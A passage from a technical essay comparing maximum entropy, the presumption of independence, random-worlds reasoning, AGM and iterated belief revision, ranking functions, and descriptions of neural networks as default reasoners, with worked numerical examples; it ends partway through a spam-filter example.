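Probabilities obey known laws, unlike the strengths in a weighted argument graph, but those laws often allow a range of values. If 30% of the people in a town own a dog and 40% own a bicycle, the share who own both could be anything from 0% to 30%. The principle of maximum entropy and the presumption of independence are two ways of choosing one figure from such a range. Here they both give 12%.

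### Choosing the least informative distribution

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of a probability distribution is zero when one outcome is certain, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that we should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. Any other choice would add information that we don't have.

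For the town, let A be "owns a dog", let B be "owns a bicycle", and let x be the probability of both. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | B | not B |
|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0.3 − x |
| not A | 0.4 − x | 0.3 + x |

The entropy is highest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which happens when

$$x(0.3+x) = (0.3-x)(0.4-x).$$

The x² terms cancel, leaving x = 0.12. This is 0.3 × 0.4, so A and B are independent. The same calculation gives independence for any other pair of probabilities. The result is defeasible. If a survey then finds that 20% of the town own both, we add that as a constraint, and A and B are no longer independent.

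### Presuming independence

The presumption of independence gives the same answer without using entropy. Christiano and colleagues propose that someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B), but knows nothing about how A and B are related, should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) and revise the estimate if they notice a connection. For numerical quantities, the rule is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. They argue that if we have to guess, we have no reason to guess a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

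The rule comes from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who gives two versions of it. The basic heuristic is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. If the events have an obvious correlation but we suspect no others, the advanced heuristic is to treat them as independent *given* whatever causes that correlation.

Pairs of primes two apart show how the versions differ. A number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so by the basic heuristic x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/ln² N. But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and an odd number is prime with probability 2/ln N. If we treat the two events as independent among odd numbers, we get

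$$\frac12 \times \left(\frac{2}{\ln N}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\ln^2 N},$$

which is twice the first estimate. Division by 3 brings it down again. The chance that neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, but independence would make it 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. After similar corrections for all the other primes, the estimate is about 1.32/ln² N.

In simple cases, maximum entropy also agrees with the advanced heuristic. If we know how often each of two events happens with and without a common cause, the distribution with the highest entropy makes them independent given that cause.

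### Three houses in a storm

The methods give different answers when several correlations overlap. Suppose that three houses, A, B and C, each lose power in 10% of storms, and that each pair loses power together in 9%. How often do all three lose power?

If this probability is t, then the probability that A and B lose power but C doesn't is 0.09 − t. The probability that only A loses power is 0.1 − 0.09 − 0.09 + t, which is t − 0.08. Neither can be negative, so t must lie between 0.08 and 0.09.

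The basic heuristic gives 0.001, because it doesn't use what we know about the pairs. With the advanced heuristic, we might treat A and C as independent given what happens to B. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081, which is in the right range. But it also implies that A and C both lose power in only 8.1% of storms, when we know the figure is 9%. We have no better reason to condition on B than on A or C, and whichever we choose, we get one of the pairs wrong.

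Maximum entropy uses all three pairs at once. The entropy is highest when

$$t(t-0.08)^3 = (0.09-t)^3(0.97-t),$$

which gives t ≈ 0.087.

Christiano and colleagues consider another way to extend the presumption of independence, using cumulants. A cumulant measures the part of a joint average that relationships among fewer of the variables don't account for. For two variables it is their covariance, Cov(X, Y), which is the average of XY minus the product of the separate averages. Presuming that two variables are uncorrelated therefore means setting their second cumulant to zero. For three variables, we can likewise set the third cumulant to zero, which gives

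$$E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)E[Z] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)E[X],$$

where E stands for the average. For the houses, let each variable be 1 if that house loses power and 0 otherwise. Each covariance is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, so the estimate is 0.001 + 3 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.025. This is far too low, and it makes the probability that only A loses power negative:

| In 1,000 storms | Maximum entropy | Third cumulant set to zero |
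|---|---|---|
| all three houses lose power | 87 | 25 |
| a given pair do, but not the third house | 3 | 65 |
| only a given house does | 7 | −55 |
| none do | 883 | 945 |

For quantities that can take any value, the two methods often agree. If we know the averages, variances and covariances, the distribution with the highest entropy is the normal distribution, whose third cumulants are all zero. But the methods can disagree when a covariance is missing. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is unknown. If we set it to zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible for a square. Maximum entropy gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42.

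Christiano and colleagues think 0.81 is probably the right guess here. They consider setting unknown cumulants to zero better than nothing but not the right answer. Their algorithm based on it, cumulant propagation, can produce impossible values of this kind.

### Defaults with costs

Maximum entropy can also support conclusions that Adams's logic can't, such as inferring that green birds fly from the rule that birds fly. Adams's logic requires a conclusion to be highly probable under every distribution that makes the rules highly probable. Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Judea Pearl (1993) instead used, for each small ε, only the distribution with the highest entropy among those that give every rule a probability of at least 1 − ε. They accepted a conclusion if its probability under that distribution approached 1 as ε approached 0.

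In many cases, we can replace the probabilities with whole numbers. Each rule has a cost, and the rank of a state is the total cost of the rules it breaks. We set the costs so that, for every rule, the lowest-ranked state that breaks it is one rank above the lowest-ranked state that follows it. (A state follows a rule if the rule's "if" part and conclusion are both true there.)

The four rules used earlier for rational closure were that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. A flying, winged bird that isn't a penguin breaks no rule, so breaking either bird rule adds 1 to the rank. The most normal penguin is a winged, flightless bird. It breaks "birds fly" and so has rank 1, so breaking either penguin rule must add 2. A flying penguin therefore has rank 2, and so does a penguin without wings. Since lower ranks are more normal, we conclude that penguins have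 wings and don't fly.

The more specific rule takes precedence without anyone stating a priority, and the drowning problem doesn't arise. Colour doesn't affect any of the penalties, so we can still conclude that green birds fly.

In Lehmann's lexicographic closure, breaking two equal defaults is less plausible than breaking one, and he cites maximum entropy in support of this feature. But the two methods can disagree about defaults of different ranks. Suppose we add the rule that birds have feathers, then learn that a certain penguin, which is definitely a bird, either flies or has neither wings nor feathers. Flying costs 2. Lacking both wings and feathers costs 3, because a penguin that doesn't fly also breaks the rule that birds fly. We therefore conclude that it flies if we use maximum entropy, but that it has neither wings nor feathers if we use the lexicographic closure, which ranks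 breaking one penguin rule as less plausible than breaking any number of bird rules.

### Counting possible worlds

The random-worlds method of Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller starts from the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to prefer one. Suppose there are N individuals. A possible world specifies all their properties and their relations to one another. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defines our degree of belief in a claim as the fraction of worlds in which the claim is true, counting only worlds that fit what we know. We usually don't know N, so we take the limit as N grows. "Birds typically fly" means that approximately all birds fly, and we also take the limit as the tolerance in "approximately" shrinks to zero.

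This leads to maximum entropy because some proportions can come about in many more ways than others. Suppose the town has 1,000 people, of whom 300 own dogs and 400 own bicycles. There are about 7,000 times as many ways for 120 people to own both as for 150. In general, the number of worlds with given proportions grows roughly as $e^{NH}$, where H is the entropy of those proportions. When N is large, nearly all the worlds that fit our knowledge therefore have proportions close to those with maximum entropy.

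This link holds only if the language is limited to properties of single things, but random worlds also works for relations. For example, if elephants typically like zookeepers but typically don't like the zookeeper Fred, we can conclude that the elephant Clyde likes another zookeeper, Eric, but not Fred.

The method gives the expected answers on specificity and irrelevance. Suppose that 30% of animals, 5% of birds and 90% of penguins can swim. If Opus is a penguin, the probability that he can swim is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 if we learn that he is old. In an example from *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, our degree of belief that a patient with jaundice has blue eyes is 0.25, because nothing suggests that jaundice is related to eye colour.

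Random worlds also avoids a failure of default logic. If we know that one of a robot's arms is broken but not which, random worlds lets us conclude that exactly one arm is usable. In a lottery with a large but unknown number of tickets, it gives probability 1 that somebody wins, even though the probability that any given ticket wins is 0.

If "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" have the same tolerance, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist is 1/2. If each rule has its own tolerance, the limit doesn't exist, because the result depends on which tolerance shrinks faster. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* shows that the method of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl is the special case in which all the rules share one tolerance.

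### How many colours are there?

Maximum entropy doesn't always lead to independence, and its answers can depend on the words we use. Suppose that 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. We might expect 20% of animals in general to be black. But since we know nothing about the colour of other animals, the method treats them as equally likely to be black or not, and the overall figure is

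$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.47.$$

Now suppose our language has three colours, and every animal is black, brown or white. A third of the other animals should then be black, and the figure falls to 0.32. We have only divided "not black" into two colours, without learning anything new about how common black animals are.

One reply is that a list of colours does carry some information, since people tend to have words for distinctions that matter. I find this only partly convincing, because a paint catalogue lists far more colours than a field guide does. A better defence comes from Halpern and Koller, who later proved that a method can't include even a weak presumption of independence if its answers never depend on how we describe a situation.

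A neural network comes with a vocabulary for describing it, the values of its neurons. But we could also describe a layer by the sums and differences of those values, and presuming that these are independent can give a different estimate from presuming that the values themselves are.

### Two coins and a bell

Pearl objected that maximum entropy ignores the direction of cause and effect. In a small case of the kind he had in mind, two people flip fair coins in separate rooms. If both coins land heads, someone rings a bell half the time; otherwise nobody does. The chance of two heads should be 0.25, but maximising the joint entropy of the coins and the bell gives about 0.293. Two heads leave us uncertain about the bell, while any other result settles it, so making two heads more likely can raise the total entropy.

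A fact about the bell has made the coins dependent, although the bell can't affect them. Christiano and colleagues want irrelevant arguments to leave an estimate unchanged, and this seems to clearly violate that condition.

The usual reply is to maximise entropy in causal order. We first choose a distribution for the coins, which gives 0.25, and then add the bell. This works, but we have to know the causal order in advance, as we did in the Yale shooting problem. For a neural network, we can use the order in which it computes its values.

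### When the calculation is too long

With n true-or-false variables there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes. For 300 variables, there are more outcomes than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can list the probabilities and maximise their entropy directly.

Some problems have enough structure to allow a shortcut. Suppose we have a row of variables, each with a variance of 1, and know only that neighbours have a covariance of 0.9. Maximum entropy then gives variables k places apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ. This lets us calculate the variance of any weighted sum of the variables in time proportional to their number. Similar shortcuts work when the known covariances connect the variables in a tree.

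For other problems, a maximum-entropy answer exists, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to approximate it in polynomial time, which would keep the work from growing exponentially as the problem gets larger. One example is finding the average of the product of six variables, given the joint distribution of each set of five.

Sometimes there is no maximum entropy distribution to approximate. Suppose that X has mean 0 and variance 1, and that X⁴ has mean 100, compared with 3 for a standard normal distribution. We can bring the entropy as close as we like to that of the standard normal by adding an extremely rare and extremely large value. Making this value rarer and larger always raises the entropy further, so no distribution reaches a maximum.

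### Is this the missing formalisation?

Maximum entropy looks like a natural candidate for the heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues want. It includes the presumption of independence as a special case, never gives a negative probability, and gives the same result whatever order we list the constraints in. The difficulty is that we get heuristic arguments one at a time, and they concern quantities that logic has already fixed.

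Fermat's last theorem is a good example. Is there a solution to a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers? Christiano and colleagues begin by presuming that being a sum of two fourth powers is independent of being a fourth power. They then revise the estimate as they notice more:

| What they notice | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | 2.8% |
| there is no solution in which a is 6 and b is no larger | 2.3% |
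| multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so it is enough to look for solutions without a common factor | 1.4% |
| in the range where the two kinds of number could coincide, both are more common near the bottom | 1.7% |
| a fourth power always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Fermat proved that there is no solution, so the correct probability was 0 throughout. For cubes, the revision is much larger. The first estimate of the probability that a solution exists is 1. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, the estimate falls to 0.

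If our constraints include the laws of arithmetic, every distribution that satisfies them gives 0 for fourth powers, so maximum entropy leaves nothing to estimate or revise. Default logic had the same problem with neighbouring primes. The same happens if the constraints include all of a neural network's weights and its input distribution.

We could instead include only the facts that someone has pointed out so far, but even a few facts can have consequences that are hard to find. In the example of the three houses, we had to work out that t lies between 0.08 and 0.09. With hundreds of overlapping constraints, it may be hard to tell whether any distribution fits them all.

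Many steps in a heuristic argument also rest on earlier estimates rather than facts. If we add an estimate as a constraint, a later correction will contradict it. If we leave it out, we have to derive it again from the facts each time, the long calculation the heuristic argument was meant to avoid. Maximum entropy is therefore more useful as a check on small cases like the three houses, where we can calculate its answer and compare it with the answer from a faster method.

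## Belief revision and repeated updating

When someone corrects an earlier estimate, they may have to give up other beliefs too, and can often choose which. Belief revision theory studies this choice for beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't hold. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the standard version, known as AGM, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

### Expansion, contraction and revision

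A belief set K contains everything that follows from its own members, so K = Th(K). There are three ways to change it:

- Expansion adds a sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing: K + p = Th(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes enough of K that the rest no longer implies p, and adds nothing.
- Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision from the other two. We first make room for p by giving up its negation, then add p:

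$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

Contraction is the hard part, because there is usually more than one way to do it. Suppose a cook at sea level believes that a pan contains pure water, and that if it is pure water, it boils at 100°C. The thermometer passes 100°C and the liquid isn't boiling. The cook has to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry. Laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so they are usually more entrenched. His exact rule is that when we contract by p, we keep a belief q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Here p is "the liquid boils at 100°C", which gives two tests:

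- "p or the law" is equivalent to the law, because p implies "if it is pure water, it boils at 100°C". The cook therefore keeps the law if it is more entrenched than p.
- The cook keeps "it is pure water" if "it boils at 100°C or is pure water" is more entrenched than p.

The law and the sentence in the second test are together equivalent to p. Gärdenfors also required that a conjunction never be less entrenched than both of its parts, so at most one of the tests can succeed. If the law is the more entrenched of the two, the cook keeps it and concludes that the pan contains something other than pure water.

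In 1988 Adam Grove gave an equivalent account using possible worlds. The worlds that fit all our beliefs are at the centre, and less plausible worlds lie in rings around them. To revise by p, we find the most plausible worlds where p is true and believe whatever is true in all of them. For the cook, a world with salty water is more plausible than one where the law fails.

### The postulates

Grove's method produces exactly the revisions that obey eight postulates:

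| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Th(K ∗ p) | the result includes all its consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | we accept the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | we add nothing beyond p and what follows from it and K |
| Vacuity | if ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | if p contradicts nothing, we give up nothing |
| Consistency | if p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | we never end up with a contradiction unless p is one |
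| Extensionality | if p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | wording doesn't matter |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | learning p and q together supports nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | if ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | if q is compatible with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing |

The Success postulate requires the revised beliefs to include the new claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as the most controversial of the first six AGM revision postulates, because some claims may be so implausible that nothing would make a reasonable person accept them.

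The AGM postulates also don't guarantee minimal change, though AGM is often described as a theory of it. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) shows that they allow "amnesic" revision, which discards every earlier belief whenever new information contradicts any of them. If a thermometer reading contradicted one of a cook's beliefs, amnesic revision would also discard the cook's belief about what day it is.

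### Recovery

Contraction has its own postulates. The one that has caused most debate is recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

Under the recovery postulate, if we give up p and then accept it again, we get all our old beliefs back. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. In the best-known counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. A friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, she learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for this was the novel.

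This happens because the contracted belief set still contains the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That sentence followed from the belief that she had a son, and giving up the belief that she had a child doesn't require removing it from the set. But the reader never had any separate reason to believe it.

Removing recovery from the theory has proved difficult. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco devised a contraction without it, called severe withdrawal. But if someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, severe withdrawal means that giving up the first belief makes her give up the second, or giving up the second makes her give up the first, or both. The same is true of any two beliefs that aren't logical truths.

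### Revision as defeasible inference

Makinson and Gärdenfors noticed that revision and defeasible consequence are two descriptions of the same thing. If we hold K fixed as our background beliefs, we can define

$$A \mathrel{|\!\sim} B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad B \in K * A.$$

B follows defeasibly from A if we would believe B after revising our beliefs, K, by A. If K contains the usual beliefs about birds and penguins, this definition gives the expected answers about Tweety.

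The translation also matches the rules of belief revision with those of nonmonotonic reasoning. Success becomes reflexivity. Subexpansion becomes rational monotonicity, so Stalnaker's example of the three composers is a problem for both of these rules. Grove's rings correspond to the levels of a ranked model.

### What happens the second time

Revising a belief set produces a new one, but the AGM postulates don't provide a new entrenchment ordering to go with it. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) note in *When is an example a counterexample?* that when we revise twice, and the second piece of information contradicts what we believe after the first revision, the postulates don't constrain how the two revisions are related.

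This permits strange behaviour in which each step obeys all eight postulates. Suppose we know that our keys are in the drawer or in the coat. Someone tells us that they are in the drawer, and we believe it. Then we open the drawer and they aren't there. We should look in the coat. But "the keys are not in the drawer" contradicts a current belief, so an amnesic reasoner discards all its earlier beliefs, including "drawer or coat".

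Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, proposed four more postulates. Each corresponds to a condition on how learning p may change the plausibility of worlds:

| | Postulate | Effect of learning p |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | if q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | worlds where p is true keep their order |
| C2 | if q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | worlds where p is false keep their order |
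| C3 | if p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | a p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world stays so |
| C4 | if ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | a p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world stays so |

C2 solves the problem of the keys. If we hear that the keys are in the drawer and then find it empty, we must end up with the same beliefs as if we had only found it empty, so we look in the coat.

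In these four postulates, K has to stand for more than a belief set. In *Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, Freund and Lehmann (1994) proved that C2 contradicts AGM if revision depends only on what we currently believe. Revising any belief set by a contradiction p gives the same inconsistent set, so revising that set by a logical truth q always gives the same result. By C2, this result must equal K ∗ q, which is K if K is consistent. All consistent belief sets would then be identical. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids this by revising belief states, which include the plausibility ordering as well as the beliefs.

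### The objection to C2

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez objected to C2 with the example of an electric circuit. We know nothing about the circuit until someone tells us that its adder and multiplier both work. We then learn that the adder doesn't work. This contradicts the first message, so by C2 we should believe only what the second message alone would support. That leaves us with no view about the multiplier, even though nothing has cast doubt on it.

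Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 treats the first message as an indivisible piece of information. If we had learned the two parts one after the other, their extra postulate would preserve our belief about the multiplier. The result then depends on whether the speaker used one sentence or two, which is uncomfortable in a theory where wording isn't supposed to matter.

Stalnaker's version of the objection uses two coins in boxes. Alice reports that the first coin shows heads, and Bert reports that the second does. Two witnesses more reliable than Alice and Bert then report that both coins show tails. Finally, Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the first coin shows heads. He doesn't mention the second coin, so we should still believe that it shows tails. But his report contradicts "both coins show tails", so C2 requires us to discard that information completely and go back to believing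 Bert.

Pacuit and colleagues think the story leaves out our assumption that the coins and the reports are independent. They outline a probabilistic model that includes the reports as events and gives the right answer. This defends AGM by adding information missing from its sentences about the coins. Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of a party held far out of town. We expect neither Pam nor Sam to go. We learn that Pam is going, and then that Sam is. If they have never met, we should still expect Pam. If we firmly believe that they dislike each other, we may decide that Pam has changed her plans. Yet in both cases, we would initially have responded the same way to any single piece of news about who was going. So even a full plausibility ordering can leave out which facts we regard as evidence about which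 others.

### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, published in 1988, give each world a whole-number rank, as rational closure does. The most plausible worlds have rank 0. The rank of a sentence p, written κ(p), is the lowest rank of any world where p is true. We believe p if κ(¬p) is above 0, and κ(¬p) measures how firmly we believe it.

New evidence comes with a firmness n. To update on p, we shift all the p-worlds down together until the lowest has rank 0, and shift the others together until the lowest has rank n:

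$$\kappa'(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w) - \kappa(p) & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } w,\\ \kappa(w) - \kappa(\neg p) + n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Darwiche and Pearl used an example in which a strange animal looks like a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then tells us that it is not a bird. Suppose we believe that it is a bird with firmness 2, then learn that it is red with firmness 1 and that it is not a bird with firmness 3:

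| The animal is | At the start | After "red" | After "not a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red bird | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a bird of another colour | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| a red non-bird | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a non-bird of another colour | 2 | 3 | 1 |

We correctly conclude that it is a red non-bird. The four postulates alone don't guarantee this, since Craig Boutilier's "natural revision" satisfies all of them but makes us stop believing that it is red. Ranking functions also handle Stalnaker's coin example if we start with no opinion, each report arrives separately, and we assign higher firmness to reports from more reliable witnesses.

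Reversing the order of the two pieces of evidence gives the same final ranks, because colour and birdhood were independent at the start. Each world's rank was the sum of a number for colour and a number for birdhood, so evidence about one feature doesn't change how firmly we hold beliefs about the other.

The order can matter if the features are related. Suppose red non-birds are rare here and start at rank 4 instead of 2:

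| The animal is | At the start | "Red", then "not a bird" | "Not a bird", then "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red bird | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| a bird of another colour | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| a red non-bird | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| a non-bird of another colour | 2 | 0 | 1 |

We end up believing that the animal isn't red in the first order, and that it is in the second. Spohn's rule gives the latest evidence exactly its stated firmness, which can overturn what we learned before.

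We could instead add a fixed penalty to every world that conflicts with a piece of evidence, then subtract a constant to bring the lowest rank back to 0. The result doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, because addition doesn't. In the second example, this leaves a red bird and a non-bird of another colour tied at rank 0, so we don't accept that the animal is not a bird, which violates Success. No rule can always satisfy Success and be independent of order, because Success requires someone who hears p and then ¬p to end up believing ¬p, and someone who hears them in the opposite order to end up believing p. A heuristic estimator's answer shouldn't depend on the order of its arguments, so the estimator can't treat each new argument as AGM treats new information.

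### Nothing to learn from a proof

AGM has a more basic problem with mathematical estimates, because a belief set already contains everything that follows from it. If someone proves q from beliefs in a consistent K, q was in K before the proof, so by vacuity revising by q leaves K unchanged (K ∗ q = K). Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. Ordinary probability theory has it too, since every logical truth has probability 1.

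Levi's defence was that a belief set describes what a person is committed to believing, which may be more than the person actually believes. On this reading, a proof helps people fulfil their commitments. But the theory describes only the commitments, which are the same before and after the proof.

AGM can't represent someone who reasonably but mistakenly expected infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes and then reasoned their way out of it. If K includes arithmetic, it implies from the start that 2 and 3 are the only such pair, so adding the expectation makes K inconsistent.

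Belief bases are one attempt to do without closure. A base is a set of sentences that a person believes independently, and the person's other beliefs depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains both beliefs. Bob's contains the first and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't.

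Bases also avoid the Cleopatra problem. If the reader's base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a child" removes both. Adding "she had a child" later does not bring either back. A base can even contain a contradiction without making every sentence an equally good starting point for repair, because the person can still tell which basic beliefs conflict.

But the standard operations on bases still require perfect logic. To contract by p, we look for the largest parts of the base that don't imply p, and someone who hasn't finished reasoning may not know which parts those are. Storing conclusions can also cause problems. Suppose Bob works out that Smith will vote for the subsidy and adds this to his base. When he learns that the party won't support it, the stored conclusion conflicts with the rule he derived it from, and he has to give up at least one of them.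 If he hadn't stored the conclusion, he would have kept the rule. A similar problem arises in Makinson's example of a lemma in default logic.

Other researchers have directly modelled reasoners with limited resources. Gilbert Harman proposed principles of rationality for them in 1986, and Renata Wassermann, Natasha Alechina and Jon Doyle later developed formal models. Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, were programs that recorded the reasons for each belief. With such a record, Bob's program could keep the rule but withdraw the stored conclusion when the reasons for it no longer held.

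## Neural networks described as defaults and as argument graphs

All the systems described so far work on sentences or arguments that somebody has written down. A neural network instead consists of units (artificial neurons) joined by weighted connections. Activity in one unit raises activity in another if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to describe such a network as a defeasible reasoner.

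### Stable states as conclusions

In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) treat a network's input as the premises and the state it settles into as the conclusions. They consider networks whose connections can form loops, so that activity keeps circulating. Many such networks settle into a stable state if the connection between any two units has the same weight in both directions.

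A pattern sets a minimum activity for each unit, and a state contains the pattern if every unit reaches its minimum. To find what follows from a pattern α, we hold the units at or above α's minimums and let the network settle. A pattern β follows from α, written α |~ β, if the stable state contains β.

Their example has four units. Unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly than unit 2 excites it. If we switch on units 1 and 2, unit 3 comes on too, so the pattern "2 and 3" follows. If we also switch on unit 4, unit 3 goes off and the pattern no longer follows.

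Of the rules in System P, reflexivity holds because we keep the input switched on. The And rule holds because a state that contains two patterns also contains their combination. Balkenius and Gärdenfors report that Cut and cautious monotonicity seem to hold together in almost all networks, but they also give a small network as a counterexample.

### Inhibition nets

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb proves exact results for simpler networks. Each unit in an inhibition net is either on or off, and the connections have no weights. Inhibitory connections block excitatory connections rather than units. A unit is on if it belongs to the input or if an active unit excites it through an unblocked connection. If the net has no cycles, each input leads to exactly one stable state.

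One of Leitgeb's nets represents the Tweety example. Unit 1 excites units 2 and 3, and unit 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Each sentence corresponds to a set of units: "bird" to {1}, "flies" to {1, 2}, "has wings" to {1, 3} and "penguin" to {1, 4}. A sentence's negation corresponds to all the units outside its set. B follows from A if the stable state that A produces includes all of B's units.

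| Input | Units on in the stable state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| bird | 1, 2, 3 | it flies, has wings and is not a penguin |
| penguin | 1, 3, 4 | it has wings and does not fly |

The drowning problem doesn't arise, but only because Leitgeb chose to block one connection and not the other. The inhibitory connection resembles Pollock's undercutting defeaters because it blocks the step from "bird" to "flies" without acting on unit 2, which another unit could still switch on.

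Leitgeb's main theorem concerns which nets obey which rules. A consistent set of statements of the form "if A, normally B" obeys System P if and only if some *antitone* net without cycles yields exactly those statements. In an antitone net, adding units to the input can switch off the other units that we use to represent sentences, but can never switch them on. (The net may also contain auxiliary units that represent nothing.)

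To prove that such a net always exists, Leitgeb starts from a preferential model and gives each state a unit, which is on when we have ruled that state out. Suppose there are two states, a normal one in which Tweety is a flying bird and a less normal one in which Tweety is a flightless penguin. A bias unit, which is always on, excites the penguin state's unit, and the flying state's unit can block that connection.

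- The input "bird" rules out neither state. The bias switches on the penguin state's unit, which leaves the flying state, so Tweety flies.
- The input "penguin" rules out the flying state. That state's unit now blocks the bias, which leaves the penguin state, so Tweety doesn't fly.

In a larger net, the bias rules out a state unless the input or the bias has already ruled out every more normal state. The units that stay off therefore represent the most normal states in which the premise is true.

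Leitgeb says that his four-unit net for Tweety also meets the theorem's conditions, but this seems to be a slip. Switching on unit 1 switches on unit 2, so the net isn't antitone, and it violates Or. The sentence "if it is a bird, it flies" follows from "bird", and it also follows from itself. Either "bird" or that sentence must be true, so by Or the sentence should follow from no input. But with no input, units 1 to 4 all stay off, so the sentence doesn't follow.

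The theorem shows that every set of statements that obeys System P has a matching net, but not that training produces antitone networks. Leitgeb also notes that a single connection in such a net usually has no meaning of its own, since the general beliefs depend on how the whole net is wired. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a network one connection at a time.

Other researchers kept the weights. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, attaches a penalty to each assumption, much as the maximum-entropy method does to each rule. He shows that this "penalty logic" can describe every symmetric network, and that every sentence of the logic can be translated into such a network. For example, a connection of weight 3 between two on-off units becomes the assumption that both are on, with a penalty of 3 for breaking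 it. *Nonmonotonic logic and neural networks* reports a similar match between weighted defaults and Hopfield networks, a kind of symmetric network.

### A spam filter as weighted defaults

In a feed-forward network, activity passes in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to the output. Each unit adds a fixed number, called its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. It then applies an activation function, such as the logistic function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

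Suppose a tiny spam filter has two inputs, "link" and "known sender". The first is 1 if the email contains a link, the second is 1 if the sender is known, and each is otherwise 0. The hidden unit H has a bias of −1, a weight of 3 from "link" and a weight of −2 from "known sender". The output, "spam", has a bias of −2 and a weight of 4 from H.

| Email | Activity of H | Activity of "spam" |
|---|---|---|
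| link, unknown sender | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| link, known sender | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| no link, unknown sender | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| no link, known sender | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, treat each unit as a concept and each input as an example of it. The more strongly an input activates a unit, the more typical an example it is. The weights then become weighted defaults:

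- typical H emails contain a link (3)
- typical H emails come from a known sender (−2)
- typical spam emails are H emails (4)

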